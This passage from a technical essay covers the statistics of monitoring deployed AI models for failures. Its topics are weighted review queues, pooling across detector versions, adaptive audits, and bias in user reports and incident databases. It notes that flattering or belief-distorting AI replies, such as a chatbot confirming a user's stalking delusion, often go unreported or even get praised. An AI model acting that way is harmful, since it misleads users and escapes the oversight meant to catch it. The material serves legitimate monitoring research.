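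TWGuard provides limited evidence that balancing the training data lowers precision. The version trained on balanced data had a false-positive rate of 0.9%, against 0.2% for the version trained with the natural share of unsafe examples. But the test set had only 532 safe prompts, so the difference is about five false positives against one. The balanced version also trained on 2,336 examples instead of 16,267, and the smaller training set may explain its lower precision as well as the balancing does.

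Reward models learn to score a model's responses from pairs in which one response was preferred, and they have the same problem of mismatched data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) weights each example by the usual ratio of target to training probability. These weights have high variance, so the paper also discusses raising them to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half, for example, would turn a weight of 100 into 10. Like clipping, this reduces variance but introduces some bias.

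*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) instead weights preference pairs to suit a particular target dataset. The pairs come from mixed sources, and language models labelled many of them, but the paper reports good results on real human preferences. These weights may well produce a better reward model, but they don't reflect how many cases each example represents, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

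### Checking probabilities on a weighted held-out sample

The training data can't show whether the weights worked, because a network that fits all its training labels gives predictions close to 0 or 1 on them with or without weights. On new transcripts, the predictions can differ greatly depending on whether the weights took effect. For example, a group with nine failures for every sound transcript in the balanced sample should get a failure probability of 0.9% if the weights took full effect and 90% if they had none.

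The developer can check whether the weights still affect the predictions by setting aside some reviewed transcripts before training. It groups them by predicted probability and, in each group, divides the weighted number of failures by the weighted total. If a group with predictions near 90% has a weighted failure rate of 0.9%, the weights have lost their effect. The developer can then correct the odds or fit a new curve from scores to weighted frequencies, without retraining. The check is just as necessary after training without weights, because the odds correction assumes that the network learned the sample's odds accurately.

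For selection by features, *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes *importance-weighted cross-validation*, which multiplies each held-out error by $P(x)/Q(x)$, and shows that this estimates the target error almost without bias. The survey also cites 2016 experiments in which estimates of a weighted classifier's error were consistently too low.

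When failures are rare, holding out test data removes scarce examples from training. In the running example, a random fifth of the reviewed sample would contain about 160 flagged failures but, on average, only 0.4 missed failures found by the audit. It would test predictions well for flagged transcripts but hardly at all for unflagged ones. The developer can instead train on all the data and test on the next audit, though each audit finds only about two missed failures.

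### Wrong labels with large weights

Correction weights also multiply reviewers' mistakes. Suppose again that reviewers mark one sound transcript in a thousand as a failure. They will make about ten such mistakes among the 9,990 flagged sound transcripts, each with a weight of 1, and about ten among the 9,890 audited ones, each with a weight of 100. The mistakes in the audited group have a total weight of about 989, nearly as much as the combined weight of all 802 real failures. Among unflagged transcripts, the model would learn what a failure looks like from two real failures and about ten mislabeled sound transcripts.

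A second review of the dozen audited transcripts marked as failures would remove most of this problem and take very little effort. *Inference-Layer Security* also reports this danger with large class weights, which lead a model to memorise a few rare examples along with their mislabels.

In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) studied how wrong labels affect the sampling of training examples. Drawing examples in proportion to the length of their gradients minimises gradient noise, but mislabelled examples tend to have long gradients and so are drawn more often. In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the researchers mislabelled the 25% of examples with the longest gradients. With this sampling rule, 83% of the examples drawn in training then had wrong labels, and the network's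 final accuracy was 10%, which is chance. *DataFlex* (2026) lists methods for training language models that also emphasise examples with a high loss, so they could have the same problem if their data contain many wrong labels.

Horváth and colleagues instead briefly train three small networks and rank all the examples by each network's loss. A mislabelled example has a high loss in all three networks, so its rank barely changes between them, while the rank of a correctly labelled example near the decision boundary varies. The sampler favours examples whose rank varies, so it draws most mislabelled examples rarely. To keep the expected gradient unchanged, it gives those examples the largest weights, up to 11.

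This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, yet accuracy in the same test rose from 74.9% with ordinary sampling to 84.5%, and the network reproduced 15% of the wrong labels instead of 94%. Horváth and colleagues suggest that correct examples undo the effect of the rare, heavily weighted visits before the network starts to memorise individual labels. If so, the benefit depends on training ending early enough.

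The large weights also raised the average squared gradient early in training to about 2.8 times that of ordinary sampling. In two further settings, one run in three collapsed until the researchers added a gradual warm-up. On clean data, the method lost 1.2 percentage points. The online tests covered only CIFAR-10, so they are weak evidence about language models.

The sampler doesn't solve the audit problem either. Its weights come from how often it draws each example, so examples with large weights are rarely drawn. An audited transcript has a weight of 100 because of the review design, and with ordinary batches the network trains on it as often as on any other.

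### Costs for individual examples

The cost of an error can differ between examples as well as between classes. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, derive each example's cost from annotator disagreement. Under their formula, an error on a comment that ten annotators all called toxic has about seven times the cost of an error on one where they split six to four. Their measure divides the cost of a classifier's errors by the largest possible cost. On a large set of online comments, a classifier with a 5.3% error rate had a cost of only 1.8% by this measure, because most of its errors were on ambiguous comments.

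Using the same costs as training weights gave inconsistent results:

| Task | Cost with ordinary training | Cost with weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1.76% | 1.79% |
| High blood pressure | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| Injured turkeys in photographs | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Wild or cultivated plants, fixed image features | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| Wild or cultivated plants, whole network fine-tuned | 9.3% | 8.8% |

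Kang and Mussmann mention Byrd and Lipton's fading effect as a possible reason, but it probably isn't the main one, since several of these models were linear classifiers with L2 regularisation, which usually can't fit every example. Kang and Mussmann suggest that cost weights help when the features predict the costs, and weighting did help on artificial data built that way.

There is also a simpler reason to expect small effects. The rule that minimizes expected loss flags an output when the expected loss from missing a failure exceeds the expected loss from a false alarm. If both kinds of error on an ambiguous comment carry the same small loss, that loss cancels from the comparison, and the best decision is the one an unweighted classifier would make.

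Focal loss reduces the influence of examples the model already gets right. At its two stronger settings, it raised the cost to between 82% and 97% on the four real datasets, because the clear-cut examples it down-weighted were the high-cost ones. Mishra and colleagues, however, selected focal loss by validation for one of their five classifiers, so its effect depends heavily on the task and the setting.

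## Pooling data from successive detector versions

The review sets so far came from one detector with one threshold. Real review sets build up over months, while developers retrain the detector and move the threshold. Pooling the months can make the recall estimate more precise. In the running example, one month's audit finds only about two missed failures and leaves a standard error of 11.3 points on recall, which a year of identical audits would reduce to about 3.3 points. But detectors rarely stay the same for a year, and the same transcript could have had a 1% chance of review in one month and a 100% chance in the next.

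### Two months with different thresholds

Suppose a developer sets a detector's flagging threshold at 0.9 in month 1 and lowers it to 0.7 in month 2. In both months, reviewers read every flagged transcript and a random 1% of the rest. Each month, 1,000 transcripts score between 0.7 and 0.9.

| Month | Threshold | Transcripts scoring 0.7 to 0.9 | Chance of review | Read | Weight | Weighted total |
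|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

An analyst who applies the current threshold to the whole file treats all 1,010 transcripts as flagged, gives each a weight of 1, and gets a total of 1,010 instead of 2,000. Weights based on the rule used in each month give the right total, as does a single *pooled weight*. Averaged over the two months, a transcript in this range had a 50.5% chance of review, so each of the 1,010 gets a weight of 1/0.505, or about 1.98, and the total is again 2,000.

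The two methods differ greatly in precision. Suppose 50 of each month's 1,000 transcripts are failures, 100 in all. Reviewers find all 50 in month 2, and the rest depends on the month 1 audit.

| Failures the month 1 audit finds | Probability | Estimate with month-by-month weights | Estimate with the pooled weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 50 | 99 |
| 1 | 31% | 150 | 101 |
| 2 | 8% | 250 | 103 |

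Month-by-month weights average 100 but never equal 100 in any single draw, and their standard error is about 70. The pooled weight stays close to 100 in the table, but the table makes it look more accurate than it is by assuming exactly 50 failures in both months. If the failure counts vary by chance around 50, the pooled weight's typical error is about 10.

### The balance heuristic

Veach and Guibas (1995) worked out the general form of the pooled weight for computer graphics in *Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering*, which shows how to combine random samples from several distributions when calculating how light travels through a scene. The main example in Veach's thesis chapter, *Multiple Importance Sampling*, is the reflection of lamps on glossy surfaces. Aiming random rays at the lamp works well when the lamp is small and the surface is rough, while choosing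 rays by how the surface reflects works well when the lamp is large and the surface is polished. The *balance heuristic* combines rays from both methods and weights each one using its average density under the two, whichever one produced it.

For a review queue, let $N_k$ be the number of transcripts in month $k$ and $p_k(x)$ the chance that month $k$'s rule would have given a transcript with features $x$. The pooled selection probability is

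$$\bar p(x) = \frac{\sum_k N_k\, p_k(x)}{\sum_k N_k}$$

and the weight is $1/\bar p(x)$. If a share $P(x)$ of the traffic has features $x$ every month, reviewers should read $P(x)\sum_k N_k\,p_k(x)$ such transcripts. Dividing by $\bar p(x)$ gives $P(x)\sum_k N_k$, the number that existed. The proof works only if $P(x)$ is the same in every month.

The thesis chapter proves that the balance heuristic's variance exceeds that of any other unbiased weighting of the same samples by at most

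$$\left(\frac{1}{\min_k N_k} - \frac{1}{\sum_k N_k}\right)\mu^2$$

where $\mu$ is the quantity being estimated. This bound is very tight for rare failures. With a million transcripts a month and a failure rate of 0.1%, the excess over two months is at most $\mu^2$ divided by 2,000,000. Even reading every transcript would leave a variance of about $\mu$ divided by 2,000,000 in the estimate of the underlying rate, so another weighting could reduce the variance by only about 0.1%.

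### Lessons from several logging policies

Off-policy evaluation in advertising has the same problem when the logs come from several old rules. A review queue fits this setting if the new rule is to read everything. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* that weighting by the pooled probabilities never gives an estimate with higher variance than weighting by each log's own probabilities.

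Their toy example has two possible inputs and two possible outputs, and the reward is 10 for the right output and 1 for the wrong one. The new rule picks the right output 80% of the time. One old rule picked it 20% of the time and the other 90%, and the data contain one record from each.

| Method | Variance |
|---|---|
| Each record weighted by its own rule | 64.27 |
| Pooled weight | 12.43 |
| Record from the poor rule thrown away | 4.27 |
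| Separate estimates, averaged by precision | 4.19 |

In the toy example, discarding half the data works better than using the pooled weight, because the poor rule's record adds more noise than information. In experiments on three labelled datasets, averaging by precision worked better when the old rules were very different, and pooling worked better when they were similar. Agarwal and colleagues found no general argument for choosing between them. The survey *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) reports that the pooled denominator gives the lowest variance among the valid weights it compares, but the toy example shows that this doesn't hold for every way of combining estimates.

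The choice matters much less for rare failures. In the toy example the average earning is 8.2, so the $\mu^2$ in Veach's bound is about 67, which allows a large gap. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, the same bound means precision averaging can do at most slightly better.

Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, settled the general question. They proved that the best estimator in a large class, which includes all those in the table, combines the pooled weight with a prediction of the outcome. In a review queue this is the doubly robust formula with $\bar p(x)$ as the selection probability. If $q(x)$ is the chance of failure given the features, its variance with $n$ transcripts is

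$$\frac{1}{n}\left(E\!\left[\frac{q(x)\,(1-q(x))}{\bar p(x)}\right] + \text{Var}\big(q(x)\big)\right)$$

The formula depends only on the average selection probability, so knowing which month a transcript came from doesn't help when traffic is stable. Reaching the minimum requires the true $q(x)$, but Kallus and colleagues show that a good estimate does as well in large samples if each prediction comes from a model fitted on other records.

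Pooling also relaxes the requirement that every output have some chance of review. If the developer ran no audit in month 1, month-by-month weights would miss that month's 50 failures in the middle range, and no correction to the weights could recover them. The pooled weight is 2, so the 50 failures from month 2 count as 100. Agarwal and colleagues and Kallus and colleagues both point out that only the average rule has to give every output a chance of review. The month 1 figure is then an assumption, because no reviewer saw any of that month's middle-range transcripts. Transcripts scoring below 0.7 still need an audit in at least one month.

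### When the traffic changes

All these results assume that the traffic is alike in every period. Suppose that 3,000 transcripts score between 0.7 and 0.9 in month 1 and 1,000 do in month 2, and that reviewers read 30 of the first group and all of the second. The pooled weight of 1.98 gives an estimate of 1,030 × 1.98, or about 2,040 transcripts. Month-by-month weights give 30 × 100 + 1,000 = 4,000, the correct total.

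A developer who has stored the scores of all transcripts can correct the count. The average chance of review in this range was 1,030 out of 4,000, or 25.75%, so the weight should be 3.88. But this correction isn't enough if the failure rate in the range also changed. Suppose the rate fell from 20% in month 1 to 5% in month 2, for a total of 650 failures. Reviewers would find about 6 failures in month 1 and 50 in month 2, and the corrected weight would turn these 56 into an estimate of about 217. Using a separate weight for each month would give 650 on average, with a standard error of about 240.

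Comparing the two estimates is only a weak test of whether pooling is safe, because the gap of 430 is less than two standard errors even though the pooled figure is wrong by a factor of three. I expect a new release of the deployed model to change failure rates at a given score, so pooling makes more sense within a release than across releases.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use the cautious method. They compute each day's estimate from that day's own sampling probabilities, then average seven days of estimates to decide whether anything has changed. They also relabel older items from time to time because the definition of a violation changes, and weighting cannot correct for that. If reviewers started counting clumsy citations as failures in month 2, the pooled data mix two definitions of failure.

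### Why the old detector has to survive

An analyst who weights each month separately needs only the probability stored at the draw, but pooled weights require each reviewed transcript's chance of being drawn under every month's rule. If only the threshold changed, the stored score is enough to work this out. If the developer replaced detector A with detector B, the analyst needs both detectors' verdicts on every reviewed transcript.

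| Flagged by | Weight if read in month 1 (A in use) | Weight if read in month 2 (B in use) | Pooled weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 100 | 1.98 |
| B only | 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose A is the running example's detector, which catches 800 of the 1,000 failures each month, and B catches 850. Both catch the same 750, so both miss 100 each month. Month-by-month weights estimate the two-month total of 2,000 failures with a standard error of about 186. Pooling removes nearly all the uncertainty about failures that only one detector catches, but it reduces the standard error only to about 142 because failures that both miss still have a weight of 100.

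The extra verdicts take little computation, since the developer has to rerun the detectors only on the 20,000 or so transcripts that reviewers read each month. Agarwal and colleagues call the need to keep old rules "a very mild assumption", because the company wrote the code and can store it. This assumption is optimistic for a detector built on a hosted language model, which the provider may withdraw, or for one that used account history as it stood at the time. A developer can avoid the problem by running the outgoing detector on newly reviewed transcripts while it is still available. If the old detector's verdicts can't be obtained either way, month-by-month weights are the only safe choice.

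### The same transcript screened twice

Averaging the chances of review works when different transcripts were screened under different rules, but not when the same transcript was screened under several. For example, a developer might keep month 1's transcripts and screen them again in month 2, so that each has two chances of review. As with two routes into the queue, a 1% chance the first time and an independent 10% chance the second time combine to 10.9%, for a weight of 9.2. Averaging the two chances would give 5.5% and a weight of 18, about twice the correct weight for each failure.

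The 10.9% combined probability assumes that the two passes sample independently. Many systems sample by computing a fixed number between 0 and 1 from each transcript's ID and reading the transcripts whose number is below a cutoff. If both passes compute the same number, every transcript in the 1% sample is also in the 10% sample, and the combined probability is 10%. Wrongly assuming independence makes little difference here, but for two passes at 10% that use the same number, it gives 19% instead of 10%.

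Rescreening the archive can also remove the need for large weights. If the developer applies the 0.7 threshold to month 1's stored transcripts and reviewers read the 990 they skipped, every transcript in the middle range has a selection probability of 1. Reading those 990 takes about a tenth of the review effort of one month's audit in the running example.

### Detectors trained on earlier reviews

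So far we have assumed that the developer set each month's rule without regard to what reviewers had found. In practice, developers train the next detector on reviewers' verdicts, and a bad audit is a common reason to lower a threshold, so later selection depends on earlier labels.

This version of the original two-month example still has 50 failures a month in the middle range, but the developer lowers the threshold to 0.7 in month 2 only if the month 1 audit finds a failure there. Otherwise the threshold stays at 0.9, and reviewers again read 10 of the 1,000.

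| Average estimate | If month 1 finds no failure (61%) | If it finds at least one (39%) | Overall average | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted failure rate | 2.5% | 5.1% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Failures, pooled weight | 50 | 102 | 70 | 100 |
| Failures, month-by-month weights | 50 | 177 | 100 | 100 |

The unweighted rate is too low on average because an audit that happens to find no failures leads to few further reviews, so its low estimate goes uncorrected, while an audit that finds one leads to a thousand more reviews, which correct its high estimate. The pooled weight also depends on the audit's result. Month 1's audited transcripts get a weight of 100 if the audit found no failures but only 1.98 if it found one, so finding a failure reduces that failure's own weight. Only the month-by-month weights are right on average, because the developer set each month's selection probabilities before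 that month's draw.

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) proves this in general. Given everything that happened before a draw, the weighted label has the right average, and averaging over the possible histories doesn't change that. The selection probability can depend on earlier labels in any way, including through a retrained detector, as long as it is above zero and doesn't depend on the label of the transcript in question. Retraining can still create blind spots, so the audit has to continue.

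Their own example is a trial of two equally good treatments. The experimenter assigns them at random for the first half, then gives the one that looks better to 90% of the remaining subjects. Over a million simulated trials, the plain average for a treatment was too low. Inverse-probability weights removed this bias, but the weighted estimates did not follow a bell curve, because a treatment that does well early goes to more subjects and so gets a more precise estimate than one that does badly.

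### Which confidence intervals survive

An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve with a stable width. In the example with the conditional threshold, there is a 37% chance that neither month's audit finds a failure in the middle range. When that happens, month-by-month weights give an estimate of zero and an estimated standard error of zero, so the interval contains only zero even though 100 failures exist.

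Given the past, the selection rule is fixed within each month, so any interval that is valid for an unchanging detector is still valid for that month. To pool two months, a developer can therefore compute a 97.5% interval for each with a method suited to rare events, then add the two lower limits and the two upper limits. The resulting interval covers the true total at least 95% of the time, no matter how the first month influenced the second. If ten transcripts sampled from 1,000 are all clean, the upper limit is about 310 failures, so two such months give a wide interval with an upper limit of about 620.

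Narrower intervals need more assumptions. Hadad and colleagues multiply each period's contribution by a second weight, which depends only on past data and can be small when the chance of selection was small. With suitable weights, the estimate divided by its standard error is normally distributed in large samples, but the estimate has some bias, which shrinks as data accumulate. One of their rules of thumb makes the second weight proportional to the selection probability. Applying this rule to the plain weighted labels turns the month-by-month estimate into the pooled one, which averaged 70 instead of 100 in the example, so the bias can be severe when finds are rare. The method also assumes that the population stays the same throughout.

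Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, show when intervals around a pooled estimate are valid. They study an analyst with a limited budget who buys records from several existing rules and chooses each purchase based on earlier outcomes, so the pooled denominator depends on those outcomes. They prove that this dependence stops mattering in large samples if the mix of purchases settles down to a fixed one that gives every relevant case a chance above some positive floor. Their algorithm forces extra purchases whenever coverage falls too low. A threshold that settles after a few months might meet these conditions, but a detector that changes with every retraining probably doesn't.

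Saco (2026), in *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities*, claims valid large-sample confidence intervals even if the selection probabilities never settle. The method divides by the observed spread of the weighted terms instead of an assumed long-run value. The log must record the probability the system actually used, after any last-minute caps, and every outcome prediction must come from earlier data only. This is a stronger claim than Hadad and colleagues make for simple averages, so a developer should simulate the review rule before relying on it. Saco also warns that the intervals hold only at a sample size chosen in advance, so a team that audits until estimated recall passes 80% can't use them.

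Other researchers design for adaptivity from the start. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use a model to choose which examples people should label, concentrating on those where its predictions are uncertain, and prove that the confidence intervals are valid. Wu (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, updates the model as labels arrive and keeps the estimate unbiased. This method needed fewer labels than an earlier sequential method in most tests on eight datasets, but comparisons with simpler methods, including uniform sampling, showed that the extra adaptivity sometimes hurts.

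Missing selection probabilities are harder to replace when selection depends on data already collected. *Adaptive Inference for Functionals of M-Estimands* (2026) proves that its confidence intervals are valid for a broad family of estimates, but assumes that the analyst knows the selection probabilities. It leaves open when estimated probabilities would be good enough.

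## User reports and red-team findings

Every weight so far came from a selection probability that someone had set or that an analyst could calculate from traffic counts. User reports have no such probability, because nobody samples them. A user has to notice a failure, mind it and take the trouble to report it, and all three depend on the kind of failure.

### Reports that depend on the failure

Suppose users notice 600 of the running example's 1,000 failures and report 5% of those. The other 400 are flattering or misleading, and users report 0.1% of them.

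| Kind of failure | Failures | True share | Reports (expected) | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticeable | 600 | 60% | 30 | 99% |
| Flattering or misleading | 400 | 40% | 0.4 | 1% |

A team that divided its safety work according to the reports would spend almost nothing on 40% of the failures.

This is *non-ignorable selection*, which depends on the unknown label, or on its unrecorded causes, even after the analyst accounts for everything on record. The term comes from the line of work that began with Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which sets out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes missing data. The main condition is that the data are missing at random, as they are when selection depends only on recorded features. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* calls this process the missing data mechanism. The developer wrote the mechanism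 for a review queue and can look it up, but the mechanism for user reports consists of the habits of a very large number of people the developer doesn't know.

Weights based on recorded features may not help. If half of 100 failures in medical conversations are noticeable to users, the expected number of reports is 2.5 for those and 0.05 for the rest. Any weight for medical conversations multiplies both figures equally, so the imbalance remains. The weights would work if some recorded feature, such as whether the assistant agreed with the user, happened to separate the two kinds of failure. The reports alone can't show whether such a feature exists.

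Even the correct weights, 20 and 1,000, would be of little use here, because there is a 67% chance that users report none of the 400 flattering or misleading failures. The estimated total is about 600 if they report none and about 1,600 if they report one.

### Who presses the button

The 0.1% is invented, but there is evidence that users sometimes rate harmful conversations favourably. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming that government agents are stalking the user. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was still above average when the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief. It was far below average when users had acted against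 their own values, and these users often expressed regret. A developer who looks for failures among the thumbs-down would therefore find the harms that users recognised and miss many of the others.

The same ratings show a rise in such conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause, but they list selection as one possible explanation. Suppose a month's ratings include 950 about plain errors and 50 about conversations of this kind, or 5%. If a better model halves the plain errors, the share rises to 50 out of 525, or 9.5%, even though the 50 haven't changed.

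People who give ratings also differ from those who don't. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant built into the health records of an academic medical center, where clinicians rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Residents used it often but rarely rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more than average. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The pooled rejection rate is 20%, but weighting by role would raise it to 46% if the two groups had asked equally many questions.

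That correction is possible because the hospital records each user's role. It still assumes that physicians who rate an answer are like those who don't, but Unell and colleagues suspect that clinicians rate more often when they have a strong reaction. Clinicians also reject correct answers that don't suit them, so a thumbs-down is only a rough sign of failure.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension with 45 frequent chatbot users, in which a second model checked each reply. Over two weeks it flagged about 43% of 6,674 replies, mostly for minor problems such as possibly made-up information or overconfidence. The extension hid the flags in the first week and showed them in the second, and afterwards nearly all the users said they were more aware of possible harms. The 43% isn't a failure rate, because the second model agreed with human labels on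 only 75% of test conversations (a second person agreed with them on 71%). But it suggests that users pass over many problems without comment.

User reports are still worth reading to learn about individual failures. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared answers that a model had revised with and without the user's feedback. Revisions made with the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, but language models acting as judges often preferred the answer that still had the problem. A developer who uses a model to screen user reports may discard failures that their detector also misses.

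The number of reports is a much weaker guide. Dobi and colleagues found that Pinterest's measured prevalence correlates only weakly with user reports.

### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents add more filters. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six. Somebody has to be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and judge it within scope. The chances of passing each filter multiply, so if a dramatic harm has an 80% chance at each one and a slow, diffuse harm has 30%, the database includes 26% of the first kind and 0.07% of the second, a ratio of 360.

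Several studies of the databases describe which harms they lose:

- *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that its two source databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up gradually seldom appear.
- *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, makes the same point about emotional dependency and subtle persuasion. None of its incidents comes from a child's own account.
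- *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, warns that reliance on media coverage overrepresents large, English-speaking AI companies.

The number of reports per incident is no better a measure of importance. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a single prolific volunteer often submits many of the reports on an incident to the AI Incident Database. One such volunteer said they stopped when new articles were no longer interesting or they ran out of time.

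Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, which they estimated to represent 2 conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Of the 12 entries, six were individual cases, three were general accounts (one based on an OpenAI statement about its users), and three were safety tests in which the testers had elicited the harmful reply themselves. The general accounts presumably make up nearly all of the 2025 estimate.

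They treat database counts as a lower limit on real harm, which doesn't hold for entries that describe tests. They also prefer trends to totals, because a stable reporting bias cancels out. If databases capture 1% of harms in each of two years, the ratio between the years is right. But a widely covered lawsuit could raise that share to 3% in the second year and triple the count with no change in harm.

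A second reporting channel can reach people the first one misses. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 volunteered reports and had a separate form for parents, siblings and partners of the person affected. A relative may well recognise a delusion that the user doesn't. The separate form makes the collection more varied, but volunteered reports still can't show how common such delusions are.

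### Modelling who reports

Economists have a standard method for non-ignorable selection, which James Heckman published in 1979. His problem was that researchers see wages only for people who work, and people who expect low wages may choose not to. The method has two steps. The analyst first predicts each unit's chance $p$ of entering the sample, using selected and unselected units alike. Then the analyst fits the outcome on the selected units with one extra term:

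$$E[y \mid x, s=1] = \beta x + c\,\lambda(p)$$

Here $y$ must be a quantity, such as the severity of a failure. The term $\lambda(p)$ is the mean of the top fraction $p$ of a standard normal distribution. If 3% of users report, the model treats them as the 3% with the strongest hidden inclination to report, whose average inclination is 2.27 standard deviations above the mean. The coefficient $c$ measures how strongly that inclination is related to severity.

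The model assumes that the hidden inclination to report and the unexplained part of severity follow a joint normal distribution. In practice it also needs something that affects reporting without affecting severity. A developer could create this by showing a more prominent report button to a random half of users. If that doubles reporting from 3% to 6%, $\lambda$ falls from 2.27 to 1.99, and the developer can measure how average severity changes among reported cases. But the goal is to estimate severity at $\lambda = 0$, where everyone reports, and the experiment covers only an eighth of that distance. The rest of the extrapolation depends on the assumed distribution. A more prominent button also won't prompt a report from a user who is pleased with a flattering answer.

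Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, explain why thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts alone can't determine the share of good answers. For each topic, an analyst has two counts but three unknowns: the share of good answers, and the rates at which users give feedback on good and bad ones. Suppose 10,000 conversations on one topic get 300 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down. Every row below fits those counts exactly.

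| Share of good answers | Good answers that users rate | Bad answers that users rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.2% | 40% |
| 80% | 3.8% | 10% |
| 60% | 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 7.5% | 3.3% |

One correction adds the missing information as a loose assumption that users rate about 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate bad ones. In a simulation where 62.5% of answers were good, the raw ratings put the share of good answers at 26%, and weighting by topic raised the estimate to 38%. With the assumption, the estimate was 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%. The interval contained the true share in all 50 repetitions of the simulation.

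This test favours the method. The simulated users rated good answers at rates between 2% and 12%, averaging exactly the assumed 7%. When they were equally likely to rate good and bad answers, the method was off by 12.5 points, while plain weighting by topic was almost exact. The simulation also treated every thumbs-up as marking a good answer, which is hard to reconcile with the ratings that Sharma and colleagues found. About 30 randomly chosen answers with reliable labels would have given an interval as narrow as 38% to 72%.

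### Sensitivity analysis and bounds

*Sensitivity analysis* shows how a conclusion changes as an unknown quantity varies. In the running example, the unknown is how many times likelier users are to report a noticeable failure than a flattering or misleading one. With the expected 30 reports of noticeable failures and 0.4 of the others, the estimated share of noticeable failures is 99% if the ratio is 1, 88% if it is 10, 60% if it is 50 (the true value) and 27% if it is 200. The claim that most failures are noticeable holds for any ratio below 75. Whether the ratio is plausibly that low is a judgment about users that can't be made from the reports alone. An actual set of reports would usually include no flattering or misleading failures, and the estimate would then be 100% at every ratio.

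Bounds need weaker assumptions. From 30 confirmed reports, a developer knows there are at least 30 failures, but without further assumptions the upper limit is nearly as useless as it was for unflagged output. If users report failures at least as readily as sound outputs, the share of failures among reports is at least as high as the share in all traffic, which gives a better upper limit. For example, if users also complained about 500 sound transcripts, failures would make up 5.7% of reports and therefore at most 5.7% of all transcripts. This assumption is reasonable for failures overall, but a developer can't apply it to flattering failures alone, because users may report those less often than good answers.

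### Capture-recapture

*Capture-recapture* comes from counting wild animals. A biologist marks some fish, releases them, and later sees what share of a second catch has marks. If one source finds $n_1$ failures, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Epidemiologists use capture-recapture to correct for cases that no register recorded, and Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 paper on this use. The formula assumes that the sources find failures independently, that the set of failures doesn't change between searches, and that the analyst can tell when two entries describe the same failure.

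In the running example, the detector flags 800 failures and users report about 30.4. Suppose the detector catches 95% of the noticeable failures and 57.5% of the others, which adds up to 800. The two sources should then share 28.7 failures, so the estimated total is 800 × 30.4 / 28.7, or about 847. That is 153 too low, because both sources are more likely to catch noticeable failures. It also puts the detector's recall at 94.5%, when it is really 80%.

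The analyst overestimates the total if the sources specialise in different failures. Missed duplicates can also inflate the total, because the analyst sees too few matches. For example, the OECD's incident monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an old incident can become a new entry. A third source lets the analyst estimate some of the dependence between sources, but a failure that nobody can notice is missing from all of them.

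When Mengesha and colleagues counted, the OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and the AI Incident Database had 1,460. If 1,000 incidents were in both, the formula would give a total of about 13,500. Because both databases rely mainly on news reports, this would be closer to an estimate of how many AI incidents reach the news than of how many happen.

### Anchoring reports to a random sample

The remedy with the weakest assumptions is to treat a user report like a classifier flag. Reviewers read every reported transcript, with a weight of 1, and a random 1% of the unreported ones, with a weight of 100. The developer doesn't need to know why users report, because it sets the chance of review for both reported and unreported transcripts.

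The audit should find 5.7 noticeable failures and 4 of the other kind. Weighting these by 100 and adding the reported failures gives 600 and 400 on average, which is the correct mix. The standard error of the total is about 310, and the share of noticeable failures is uncertain by about 15 percentage points. Reports hardly reduce this uncertainty because they include only 3% of failures. Adding them to the queue from the running example would change the weight of fewer than two of the 200 missed failures from 100 to 1. Reports do give reviewers and detectors new kinds of failure to look for.

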